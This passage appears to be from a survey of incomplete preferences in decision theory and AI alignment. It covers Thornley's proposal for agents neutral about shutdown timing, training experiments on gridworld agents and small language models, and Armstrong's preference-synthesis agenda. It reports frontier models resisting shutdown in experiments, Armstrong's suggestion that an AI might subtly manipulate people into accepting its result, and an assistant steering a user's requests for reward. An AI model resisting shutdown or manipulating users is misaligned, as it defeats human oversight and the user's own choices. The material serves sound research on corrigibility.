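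The rule never makes the agent act against a preference, as long as its preferences are transitive and it knows which trades are coming. Suppose it has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. Because it knew this choice was coming, it would not have turned down X if both Y and Z were worse. If only Y is worse than X, the rule requires the agent to choose Z. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred Y to Z, but then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, contradicting the assumption that only Y is.

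The drawback is that the agent's choices depend on its past. An agent that gave up A+ for B will refuse to trade B for A, while an agent with the same preferences that has held B from the start may accept. Gustafsson and other critics of resolute choice consider this irrational. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, replies that a designer only needs an agent that can keep to a plan, which is plainly possible. The agent also has to remember what it turned down. If it loses its records between the two offers, a trader can still lead it from A+ to B to A.

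Thornley argues more broadly that none of the theorems Yudkowsky and others cite for consistency shows that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Neither the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem nor Savage's version of it concerns dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do describe bets that guarantee a loss, but they restrict only an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem connects undominated policies with expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms also assume completeness, so an agent with unranked pairs escapes them too, at least as they stand. If its preferences form a cycle, however, the simple money pump still works, because the agent ranks every pair in the cycle.

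### Whether the agent will complete its own preferences

The AI researcher John Wentworth once agreed that unranked pairs were harmless, but he later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that an agent with such pairs has a reason to get rid of them. They imagine the two utility functions as two people who share a pizza, each of whom can veto any swap. John likes pepperoni (A+) best, then mushroom (A), then anchovy (B). David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. If they have a mushroom pizza, John vetoes a swap to anchovy, so they never get the chance to swap anchovy for pepperoni, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

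Before any trading starts, John could promise not to veto anchovy in exchange for David's promise not to veto pepperoni. This might be a bad deal for David if offers of pepperoni are much more common. Wentworth and Lorell therefore let chance decide which promises take effect, and set the probabilities so that John and David get anchovy exactly as often as before. The only change is that they get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often.

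The same trick works for the agent that values A+ at (4, 2), A at (3, 1) and B at (1, 5). Suppose it is equally likely to start with A or B and gets at most one offer. If it starts with A, there is a 40% chance that someone offers it B. If it starts with B, there is an 80% chance that someone offers it A+. An agent that refuses every offer ends up with A half the time and B half the time, for an average of (2, 3). Suppose instead that it commits in advance to swap A for B whenever it can, and to flip a coin to decide whether to swap B for A+. It then moves from A to B 20% of the time and from B to A+ 20% of the time. It ends up with A in 30% of cases, B in 50% and A+ in 20%, for an average of (2.2, 3.2), which is higher on both utility functions.

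After the coin flip, a single utility function fits what the agent does. If the result was to accept A+, the agent ranks A+ over B over A. If not, the only pair it still leaves unranked is A+ and B, and a function that gives those two the same number fits its behavior. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents will tend to commit themselves until one utility function describes them, which would be a problem for any safety plan that relies on unranked pairs.

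In a comment on the essay, Thornley answers that the argument works only against agents that refuse every unranked swap. He proposes a rule he calls Caprice, under which the agent considers every sequence of trades open to it, rules out any whose result is worse than another's, and picks arbitrarily among the rest. If it starts with A and knows that it can reach A+ through B, it rules out staying with A. It therefore accepts B, and may or may not go on to A+, avoiding the loss without needing a commitment.

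Wentworth objects that real agents seldom know which trades are coming. Thornley replies that an uncertain future trade can be treated as part of a gamble. If there is a 50% chance that someone will offer A+ after the agent takes B, and the agent would accept, then taking B now is an even gamble between A+ and B, with an average value of (2.5, 3.5). A is worth (3, 1). The agent ranks neither the gamble nor A above the other, so it may choose either without pursuing a dominated strategy. If the agent has no idea that A+ might become available, missing it gives the agent no reason to change its preferences.

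This answer depends on when the agent makes its plan. In the example with the 40% and 80% chances, an agent that applies Caprice only after it learns whether it holds A or B may refuse every offer, because Caprice allows each refusal on its own. If it had planned before learning this, it would have seen that refusing everything gives an average of (2, 3) when (2.2, 3.2) was available. So it has to choose a plan before it learns which one it holds, and then keep to that plan.

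Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer, or a training process, might complete the preferences of a short-sighted agent, but he doubts that this would always help. Suppose the agent must choose between A and B. Half the time, choosing B would lead to an offer of an improved A, and half the time, choosing A would lead to an offer of an improved B. If the agent doesn't look ahead and picks A with probability p, its chance of ending up with something worse than it could have had is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p). This is 0.5 whatever p is, so making the agent always choose A or always choose B doesn't help. If the first case instead occurs 60% of the time and the second 40%, making the agent always choose B cuts the chance to 40%, but only looking ahead can cut it further.

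Thornley concedes that an agent with unranked pairs has nothing against completing its preferences, because filling a gap never makes it do anything it ranks as worse. The agent's own rule even fills some gaps, since after turning down A+ it treats B as better than A. Thornley thinks the agent might need a very long time to fill all its gaps this way, and he described its indifference to filling them as an unsolved problem. For a designer who needs the gaps to last, this indifference is a more serious worry than the money pump, because the agent might close a gap for any trivial reason, such as making its decisions faster.

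### Mira's gamble

Unranked pairs also cause problems when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose someone offers Mira a coin flip that Lederman calls the Hard Game. On heads she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles, and on tails she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks. She ranks neither result above or below what she has now. On average, though, she gains one matchstick and one marble, which she would gladly accept if offered outright.

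Lederman finds it odd that Mira should want the coin flip when she wants neither of its results. He states this as a principle, Negative Dominance: anyone who prefers one gamble to another must prefer some possible prize of the first to some possible prize of the second. So Mira should not prefer the Hard Game to what she has, according to this principle.

But independence requires her to prefer it. Mira values extra marbles and extra matchsticks at a steady rate and doesn't mind risk as such. She is therefore indifferent between what she has and an even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks, and likewise for four marbles. By independence, she is also indifferent between what she has and a roll of a four-sided die that combines the two gambles. Now improve two of the prizes. (The first number in each pair is matchsticks, the second marbles.)

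| Roll | Original prize | Improved prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| 2 | (−4, 0) | (−4, 4) |
| 3 | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| 4 | (0, −4) | (4, −4) |

Mira must prefer the improved roll to what she has. Rolls 1 and 4 both give her four matchsticks, together with an even chance of losing no marbles or four. She values that chance the same as losing two marbles, so those rolls are worth (4, −2) to her. Similarly, rolls 2 and 3 are worth (−2, 4). By independence, the improved roll is as good as an even chance of (4, −2) or (−2, 4), which is the Hard Game.

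The puzzle bears directly on the theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, which assumes independence. Suppose each of Mira's utility functions is a weighted average of matchsticks and marbles, with the weight on matchsticks ranging from a quarter to three quarters. Each prize of the Hard Game is then better than what Mira has at one end of the range and worse at the other. The game as a whole has an expected value of 1 at every weight, so it is better than what she has on all the functions. Anyone who uses this representation therefore has to give up Negative Dominance. Lederman also develops a theory that gives up independence instead, and he considers whether the puzzle shows that preferences ought to be complete. With a single weight the conflict disappears, because at any weight at least one of the two prizes is better than what Mira has.

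Giving up Negative Dominance seems like the smaller sacrifice for modelling, since it keeps the mathematics intact. But it means that Mira would pay for a coin flip between two trades but not for either trade itself, even though she doesn't like coin flips for their own sake.

### Agents that don't care how long they run

Thornley wants to use unranked pairs to keep AI agents from resisting shutdown. An agent that can achieve more by running for longer has a reason to stop people from switching it off. If its preferences are complete, it will have no preference between a short run and a long one only when they are exactly tied, and making either slightly better or worse breaks the tie. If it leaves the two unranked, it can still have no preference between them after such a change.

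Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, a condition he calls POST. He defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. An agent that wants paperclips would prefer a ten-hour run with more paperclips to one with fewer, but would have no preference between a ten-hour run and an eleven-hour one, however many paperclips each produced. Mira, by contrast, would form a preference if one of her options improved enough.

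An agent that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would not be very reassuring. Thornley argues that the agent won't choose this way, because in the real world every action leaves some chance of a short run and some chance of a long one. In his example, the paperclip agent knows that people want to switch it off. If it allows them to, it makes one paperclip in the first step and has a 10% chance of surviving to make two more in the second. If it resists, it makes none in the first step, because resisting takes effort, but has a 90% chance of making two in the second.

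| | Short run | Long run | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90%) | 3 paperclips (10%) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10%) | 2 paperclips (90%) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown because resisting makes a long run more likely. This is the only advantage of resisting, since allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip whether the run is short or long. The POST agent has no preference for long runs over short ones, so Thornley concludes that it will always allow shutdown.

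This last step needs more than unranked pairs. If one of the agent's utility functions counted total paperclips, it would rank resisting above allowing. The functions would then rank the two options differently, and the agent would have no preference between them. Thornley adds a condition that an agent won't give anything up to make one outcome likelier than another when it has no preference between them. He compares this to a customer with no preference among ice cream flavours, who won't bribe the shopkeeper to rig the wheel that decides which flavour they get for free. He expects agents to learn this in training, since an agent that wastes its user's money on such bribes will score badly. Even with this condition, his proof covers only cases in which the agent has to give something up to resist shutdown.

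### Training and testing such agents

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reward that trains an agent to choose at random between different lengths of time before shutdown. The reward shrinks when the agent keeps choosing the same length. The paper tested this on simple agents in a single gridworld, a small board on which the agent moves from square to square. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to neural networks and many gridworlds. In one of these, the agent has two moves before shutdown, enough to reach a coin worth 2. If it steps on a button, it gets a third move and can reach a coin worth 4.

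The agent plays the same gridworld 32 times in a row without any memory of its earlier runs. In run number i, its reward for a coin worth c is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a number below 1 (here 0.9), a is how many earlier runs had the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could have collected at that length. Dividing by m makes the best short run and the best long run worth the same. Suppose the agent has chosen the long run four times out of four. On its fifth run, another long run multiplies its reward by 0.9², or 0.81, and a short run multiplies it by 0.9⁻², or about 1.23. The agent can't remember which length it chose last time, so it can't simply alternate. Its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as it can.

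Cullen and colleagues trained agents on 976 gridworlds with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 gridworlds built from designs the agents had not seen. For comparison, they trained default agents rewarded only for the value of the coins. They measured each agent's neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it splits evenly between two lengths. Usefulness is the share of the coins available at its chosen length that the agent collects.

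A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports tests on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which the researchers trained on 2,048 written prompts. One prompt contains an instruction to write a policy memo and a choice between a 40,000-step run that scores 7 or 6 and a 60,000-step run that scores 10 or 8. The table gives results on unfamiliar gridworlds and tasks. For the language models, "before" means before this training.

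| Agent | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, default reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO, new reward | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, default reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, new reward | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Qwen, before | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Qwen, after | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama, before | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Llama, after | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The gridworld agents did not split their choices evenly. A steady split of 78% to 22% would score about 0.76. The researchers were surprised that these agents were more useful than the default agents, which did better on the training gridworlds. They suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from memorising those gridworlds.

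A harder test is whether this training stops a model from giving up part of its score to delay shutdown. In one of 500 test prompts, the model is drafting a speech for a mayor. It has a 60% chance of a short run, which would produce a speech scoring 4, and a 40% chance of a long run, which would produce one scoring 9. It can spend effort to change the chances to 30% and 70%, but the speech would then score one point less whether the run was short or long. The expected score would rise from 6 to 6.5, so a model that maximised its expected score would spend the effort, but a neutral one would not.

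Training reduced Qwen's average probability of choosing to influence shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. Choosing more randomly would have moved both figures towards 0.5, so the models learned something more specific than to choose at random. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the likelier choice fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to 0% for Llama. But Thornley's theory requires a neutral agent never to give anything up for such influence, and models that chose according to these probabilities would still do so about a quarter of the time. Llama also generalized too broadly, becoming reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at both lengths. In an earlier test with a smaller Llama model, training reduced the rate at which it influenced a human overseer from 91% to 47%, which is hard to distinguish from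 random choice.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that neutral agents give up too much performance. In the gridworld with coins worth 2 and 4, an agent that always presses the button collects 4, and one that presses it half the time averages 3. If the larger coin were worth 4,000, the neutral agent would still take the smaller one half the time. The measure of usefulness does not capture this loss, because it compares the agent only with others that ran for the same length of time.

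Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they shouldn't pay their taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they will wish they had kept the money. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a shady character offers to protect a driver's parked car for $10. He replies that the reasoning fails for the driver, who prefers an intact windscreen to a smashed one, whereas the POST agent has no preference between a long run and a short one. That defends the agent's logic, but its user may well prefer the longer run. In the mayor's speech example, the user of a perfectly neutral agent would give up half a point of expected score.

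Whether that drawback is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without such training. Thorstad thinks the case for expecting catastrophic resistance is incomplete. An agent that cares about what people want would treat a request to shut down as evidence that carrying on will do harm. Thornley intends his proposal for agents that still don't care about what people want after training. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for another problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models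 by explaining exactly how to comply, which suggests that unclear instructions caused at least part of it.

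## The case for repairing human preferences into one consistent set

A designer can decide whether an AI agent should rank every pair of options, but nobody designed human preferences, which contain gaps and contradictions. A doctor, a government or an AI system that acts for someone still has to choose. Some economists and AI researchers therefore think that anyone who acts for a person needs one consistent ranking. They disagree about whether the person already has that ranking, obscured by mistakes, or somebody has to build it.

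### Correcting mistakes, or keeping what every choice agrees on

Economists usually judge a policy by whether it gives people what they prefer. This requires preferences that stay the same from one context to the next, and psychologists have found many that don't. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes and criticizes a common response, in which economists treat departures from the standard theory as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences that a person would have acted on after reasoning correctly. The paper calls this preference purification.

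The patient in the earlier example accepts an operation when told that "90% survive" but declines it, and takes a drug instead, when told that "10% die". Both statements describe the same risk, so an economist who purifies preferences will treat at least one of her answers as a mistake and ask what she would choose if she saw that the statements were equivalent. If she would choose the operation, then she preferred it all along, and a doctor who accepted her refusal gave her the wrong treatment.

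Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid guessing what the patient would have chosen. Roughly, they rank x above y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available. The patient chooses the operation under one wording and the drug under the other, so neither ranks above the other. Now suppose a second hospital offers the same operation with a lower survival rate of 80%. If she never chooses the second hospital when the first is available, however the doctor words the question, the first ranks above the second. If the wording also changes her choice between the second hospital and the drug, her preferences have the same pattern as those of the agent that preferred A+ to A and left B unranked against both.

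This rule also breaks up cycles. Suppose the stamp collector takes A over B, B over C and C over A, and takes A when all three are on offer. She never takes B when A is available, or C when B is available, so A P* B and B P* C. But she has taken each of A and C when the other was available, so those two stay unranked. The resulting ranking contains no cycle, though it isn't transitive, and a dealer can recommend A knowing that nothing ranks above it. Bernheim and Rangel show that, under weak assumptions, P* never contains a cycle. They also show that no other standard can rank more pairs without overruling some choice.

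In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim sees it as an advantage that this method requires no assumptions about people's underlying objectives, which an economist may be unable to check. But the method leaves some options unranked. A doctor can use it to rule out the worse hospital, but not to choose between the operation and the drug. And if the patient even once ticks the box for the worse hospital by accident, the method no longer ranks that hospital below the better one.

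Bernheim and Rangel allow for refinements. For example, an economist who learns that the patient misheard the doctor could discard that choice and rank the options by the others. This seems sensible, but it means deciding that some choices were mistakes. Anyone who wants a complete ranking will have to make many such decisions, and so will do much the same work as an economist who purifies preferences.

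### Whether there is a rational agent inside

Infante and colleagues object that purification implicitly assumes an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped in an outer psychological shell that distorts them. The patient's case shows why this might be a problem. By reasoning correctly, she can learn that the two statements are equivalent, but not how to weigh a 10% risk of death against years of taking a drug. She might understand the statistics perfectly and still lean towards the operation when she pictures surviving it, and away from it when she pictures dying. In that case, correcting mistakes in her reasoning would not give her a settled ranking. Thoma (2020), discussing a later book by Sugden, calls the critique powerful.

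Defenders of purification usually reply that they don't need to assume an inner agent. The philosopher Daniel Hausman was among the first to answer the critique, though Infante and colleagues acknowledge in their response, *On the Econ within*, that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise. *The econ within or the econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. An economist who relies on the structural kind can ask which consistent preferences would fit the patient's other attitudes, such as a belief that wording shouldn't affect medical decisions, without assuming there is a perfect reasoner inside her.

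That seems a good answer to the charge of bad psychology, but it doesn't guarantee a unique result. The patient could become consistent by always accepting the operation or by always refusing it, and her belief about wording is compatible with either. Experimenters can check whether people settle on one answer once they see the contradiction. If they don't, the economist can't recover a ranking from their preferences and has to construct one by choosing for them.

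### Armstrong's procedure

In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, published a research agenda for turning one person's conflicting preferences into a utility function that an AI could act on. He put the chance that this would lead to safe AI at 10% or more, and the chance that some of the ideas would help other approaches at 95%.

In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong describes a diner who swaps chocolate mousse for cherry pie and cherry pie for maple pie, then stops after noticing that the next swap would lead back to the mousse. The diner's final dessert depends on the order of the offers. Armstrong would rather settle such conflicts deliberately, because otherwise a person's preferences will drift with whatever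 comes along. He doesn't claim that people have utility functions, but he expects those who learn to edit their own minds to move towards them anyway, to avoid pointless losses.

Shah objected that utility functions can fit any behaviour. Armstrong sees this flexibility as useful, because it lets him express human values as a utility function without having to leave anything out.

Armstrong's procedure starts by eliciting what he calls partial preferences. He had helped to prove that what a person wants can't be inferred from behaviour alone, so he looks for preferences in people's mental models. Someone might picture an evening at the cinema with a friend and one without, and judge the first better without considering the rest of the universe. To elicit a partial preference, a researcher asks a short hypothetical question that doesn't take the person far from their present state of mind,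 because a long description could create a preference that wasn't there before.

Armstrong asks whether ten firefighters should try to save a relic from the fire at Notre-Dame if there is a 10% chance that all of them would die. His answer drew on the value of medieval objects, the feelings of worshippers and the years of life that young firefighters would lose. He therefore counts this answer as a collection of partial preferences rather than a single preference.

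The AI also has to work out what the person's concepts refer to. Armstrong would test this by prediction. If some pattern of brain activity stands for rabbits, the AI should be able to use it to predict that a rabbit is nearby or that the person is about to mention one.

Next, the AI represents each partial preference as an ordering over possible worlds that leaves most pairs unranked. "The more people smile, the better the world" ranks two worlds only if they are alike in everything except the number of people smiling. In an early version, Armstrong turned such an ordering into numbers by spacing the worlds in each chain of ranked worlds evenly around 0. If a chain has n + 1 worlds, the one with k worlds below it gets 2k − n. The worlds in a chain of four therefore get −3, −1, 1 and 3, and any world the preference doesn't rank gets 0.

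A reader pointed out that centring each chain of preferences on 0 can make prosperous worlds score no better, on average, than desperately poor ones. This would happen if someone ranked the prosperous worlds by how sociable they are, and the poor worlds by how well they look after people. The AI would need a further partial preference, for prosperity over poverty, to correct the result.

Some preference orderings are circular. Armstrong's example is the view that Australia's cities get nicer as you go clockwise along the coast. Every city then ranks at least as high as every other, so he merges them into a single point with one utility. He expects such circles to be rare within one mental model.

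The AI then puts the preferences on a common scale, because the units of a utility function are arbitrary. Armstrong sets the best possible outcome to 1 and the average outcome to 0, though he says he has found no method with all the properties one would want. His method can behave oddly when options are added. Suppose someone values three holidays at 10, 5 and 0, which become 1, 0 and −1. If a brochure adds three more holidays worth 0, the average falls from 5 to 2.5, and the second-best holiday rises from 0 to 1/3. The gap between the best two shrinks by a third, so this preference counts for less against the person's other wishes, even though their feelings about those two holidays haven't changed.

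Finally, the AI weights each preference by how strongly the person holds it and adds them up. It combines preferences about the person's own identity, such as wanting to believe only the truth, in a way that keeps any one of them from losing too much. The AI then adjusts the weights to reflect the person's preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone may want to be thin and also want the cake in front of them. If they would like to care more about the long term, the preference for being thin counts for more, though the preference for cake still counts for something.

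### A robot with conflicting preferences

Armstrong works through the procedure in *Full toy model for preference learning*, where a robot sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. The robot prefers a red cube in the right bin to one in the wrong bin with a weight of 20. It also prefers the right bin to the floor, and the floor to the wrong bin, each with a weight of 12. The order of these preferences is consistent, but their strengths are not, because the two steps through the floor add up to 24 instead of 20.

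Armstrong's results match a simple formula. Choose the utilities that minimise

Σ w × (U(x) − U(y) − w)²,

where the sum runs over every preference for some x over some y, and w is its weight. Each preference pulls the gap between two utilities towards its own weight, and stronger preferences pull harder. If the floor gets 0, the right bin u and the wrong bin −u, the robot has to minimise

20(2u − 20)² + 12(u − 12)² + 12(u − 12)².

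The minimum is at u = 10.46, a compromise between the 10 implied by the direct comparison and the 12 implied by the other two comparisons. For blue eggs, which the robot cares less about, each of these weights is 3 lower.

The robot also has preferences about its preferences. One of these, with a weight of 1, is to treat cubes and eggs alike. This preference moves every weight by 1 towards equality, as the table shows.

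| | Red cube, before | Red cube, after | Blue egg, before | Blue egg, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right bin over wrong bin | 20 | 19 | 17 | 18 |
| Right bin over floor | 12 | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| Floor over wrong bin | 12 | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| Utility of the right bin | 10.46 | 9.84 | 8.60 | 9.22 |

Cubes still matter slightly more than eggs. With a weight of 1.5 or higher, the wish for equal treatment would have removed the difference.

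The same formula can break a cycle among several preferences. Suppose the taxi passenger prefers San Francisco to Berkeley and San Jose to San Francisco, each with a weight of 4, and Berkeley to San Jose with a weight of 1. The formula gives San Jose a utility of 2.5, San Francisco 0 and Berkeley −2.5, so an AI acting for the passenger would go to San Jose and stay there. If all three weights were equal, the cities would get equal utilities and the AI would have no reason to call a taxi.

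The toy model also produced a result that Armstrong calls odd. Objects arrive on a conveyor belt, and the robot dislikes each step that an egg moves to the right, but it has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg anywhere else. The procedure centres the values for the belt on 0, so it gives an egg at the left end a positive utility, as if the robot wanted it there. The common-sense values would start at 0 and fall as the egg moves right. The problem disappears only because Armstrong also gave the robot a preference that nothing except the bins should matter, which cancels its weak preferences about the belt. Real people may not have a preference like this.

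### What makes one construction right

Armstrong says that the utility function is constructed, so it can't be judged by how well it matches a true ranking. He aims only for an adequate result, which should not strongly contradict what the person wanted at the start, unless they wanted it because of a false belief. For instance, if someone wants to date a particular person because they think it will make them happy and respected, the AI should keep happiness and respect as goals and discourage the relationship if it would bring neither.

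Small changes to the procedure should also never lead to disaster. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong considers someone torn equally between maximising total happiness and maximising average happiness. A powerful AI might create a very different future if it weighted the two goals 45 to 55 instead of 50 to 50. Armstrong accepts this as long as the person, given all their other preferences, would find both futures acceptable.

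He is suspicious of a more ambitious standard, reflective equilibrium, in which a person revises their preferences until they fully endorse them all. A very simple set of preferences can easily pass that test. He imagines a version of himself who wants to be more compassionate and becomes slightly more so at each step. He comes to value insects as much as people, then rocks as much, and finally gets rid of people because they damage mountains. Each version approves of the next, but the original would be horrified by the last.

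Armstrong's tests are good at ruling out results like this, but several constructions often pass them. Suppose the patient prefers the operation with a weight of 5 when she hears about survival, and the drug with a weight of 3 when she hears about death. The robot's weights are averages over many phrasings of each question, and the AI could average the patient's in the same way. If it uses each wording half the time, the operation wins by 1. If it mentions survival in fewer than three eighths of its questions, the drug wins. Neither result is disastrous, and each agrees with something she said. Her treatment therefore depends on the mix of questions, and she may have no view about which mix is fair.

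Armstrong knows his procedure contains many such choices and hopes they won't matter much. That is plausible when a person's strong preferences agree, as they do in opposing human extinction. It is less reassuring for close decisions, where people might most want help.

People may also refuse the result. Armstrong expects most of them to reject an AI's account of what they want simply because an AI produced it. He suggests letting people help construct the account. He has also suggested that the AI might subtly manipulate people into accepting the result if it seemed safe enough. Manipulation would undermine the whole approach, because a person's agreement would then be no evidence that the AI had respected what they wanted.

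Armstrong considers contradictions easier to handle than situations for which people have no preferences. In the toy model, the robot meets an object that is purple, halfway between red and blue, and has twenty flat faces, so it is nearly round but has sharp edges. This robot notices edges, so it treats the object as a cube, but another might treat it as an egg. Armstrong's human example is a race of people bred to want to be slaves, though they don't enjoy it. Most objections to slavery depend on slaves being unwilling, so it is unclear how those objections apply. He later worked on this problem as concept extrapolation, which AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) describes as extending an AI's concepts sensibly to different situations.

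### Steiner's objections

Charlie Steiner, in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019), likes the agenda more than most proposals of its kind but thinks it has too many hand-designed parts. He compares it to early image recognition. Researchers spent years designing features and reasoning steps that people could understand, and then much larger models with almost no such features did better. The computer scientist Rich Sutton calls this pattern the bitter lesson. Steiner also compares Armstrong to an engineer who designs a dam before learning how water and concrete behave, because the best design may depend on facts about learning human values that nobody knows yet.

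When the interviewer raised the bitter lesson, Armstrong replied that researchers can measure success in image recognition. They can check whether a program labelled a picture correctly, and drop a hand-designed part if the program does better without it. No such check exists for a person's overall preferences, because anyone who had the right answer would already have solved the problem. His own rules, such as not oversimplifying, are meant to prevent disasters that more data would not reveal.

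This is a fair reply to the charge of too much design, but it doesn't address Steiner's other worry. The procedure lets people's views about how to reason change how the AI combines their other preferences, and Steiner thinks people often say things about reasoning that would be disastrous if an AI put them into practice. Armstrong's procedure has some protection against this, because strong ordinary preferences, such as not wanting everyone to die, count against a bad principle. A weakly held principle can't override them, but a person might hold a bad principle strongly.

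Steiner also doubts that an AI would pick out the right concepts just by learning to predict people. Human values use concepts at a particular level of detail, and an AI may use a finer one to predict more accurately. Today, someone who wants to be healthy and someone who wants to keep all their organs in working order would make much the same choices. With better technology, the first might agree to become a cyborg and the second might refuse.

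A commenter suggested that the AI could list every reasonable interpretation of what a person wants, invent cases where the interpretations conflict, and ask the person about those. This might settle the cyborg question. Steiner answered that people's judgements become unreliable in unfamiliar cases like these, partly because they want to protect their self-image, so the AI should treat their answers as evidence about them rather than as instructions. Armstrong is also wary of these answers and would give them less weight, even when the person feels certain. He would also have the AI steer away from futures in which familiar moral categories stop making sense.

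## The case against building on preferences

Armstrong's procedure collects preferences, weighs them and adds them up. Some philosophers, economists and AI researchers doubt that preferences can bear this much weight, however carefully anyone combines them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, make this case for AI. They borrow the word "preferentist" from the philosophy of welfare and attribute four theses to the approach they oppose:

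- People act roughly as if they maximise a utility function that represents their preferences.
- Rational agency means maximising expected utility, and researchers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
- To align an AI system with one person, make it satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
- To align it with many people, make it satisfy their combined preferences as far as possible.

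They say that most approaches to AI alignment assume at least two of these. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, researchers fit a reward function to the comparisons, and training pushes the model towards answers that score highly. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adopts the "preferentist" label and adds that such methods treat people's preferences as if they were all alike and never changed.

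### What lies behind a preference

A preference ranks two options without giving the reason. Suppose someone picks one film over another because it is more artistic. An observer who records only the choice can't tell whether she would also like a third film that is just as artistic but an hour longer. He could make a better guess if he knew her reason. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore think an AI system needs to learn the concepts people use to evaluate things, such as honesty, health or helpfulness. Applying these concepts takes some work, since judging whether an action was helpful, for instance, requires estimating what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought it closer.

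One proposed model of human choice has three stages: evaluate, commensurate, and decide. For example, someone must either stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She evaluates the options separately for freedom, where staying wins, and for security, where moving wins. She then tries to commensurate the two, or weigh them on a common scale. People easily do this with quality and price in a supermarket, but she may find no way to do it here. In that case she has no preference between the countries, though she still has to decide. A set of utility functions can represent her lack of preference, but not her reasons for it.

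Defenders of preferences can reply that a utility function may take values such as helpfulness and honesty as inputs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that this is an improvement, but they object that a single utility function still requires every value to be tradable against every other, and that it does not justify the rates of exchange.

There is some evidence that preference data reveal little about values. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) analysed conversations in which people chose between chatbots' answers and explained why. All the conversations were about values or controversial subjects, yet only 11.4% of the explanations explicitly mentioned agreement with the person's values. The general quality of the answer mattered more. The 11.4% figure depends on how a language model sorted the explanations. Values probably influenced a larger share of choices, because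 people may not mention a reason they take for granted. The result counts against inferring values from ordinary comparisons, but not against every use of preferences, since researchers could ask people to compare answers on values alone.

### Why expected utility may not be binding

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also deny that a rational agent must maximise expected utility. They rely partly on Thornley's argument that an agent can avoid exploitation without ranking every pair of options, and on Bales's argument that the drawbacks of consistency outweigh its benefits. They add that working out what one prefers can take too much computation. Suppose a planner prefers road networks on which a lorry can visit every town in under 500 kilometres. To compare two networks, she has to solve the travelling salesperson problem, and nobody knows a method that is fast on all large maps. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues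 cite a 2022 result by Modibo Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can both obey the axioms and choose the best option in a reasonable amount of time. It can either approximately maximise its utility, or obey the axioms and do even worse by its original goals.

Critics' deeper objection is that expected utility theory takes an agent's basic preferences as given. It doesn't help decide whether a democracy may give up some equality for efficiency, or how to value the lives of animals. This is true, but one can require consistency without claiming that it is enough for good values.

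A more practical worry for designers is that an assistant with consistent preferences might steer what its user asks for. Suppose an assistant earns an average reward of 0.9 for drafting an email and 0.5 for preparing a tax return. If it maximises its total reward over many tasks, it gains 0.4 each time it talks the user into asking for an email instead of a tax return. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving it preferences only between courses of events in which the user sets the same tasks at the same times. It would then try to do each task well but have no preference about which tasks it gets. This adapts Thornley's proposal for agents with no preference about how long they run. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that nobody knows how to build such an assistant at scale, and the later experiments on Thornley's idea trained models to be neutral about the length of a run, not about the user's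 requests.

### An assistant whose user contradicts himself

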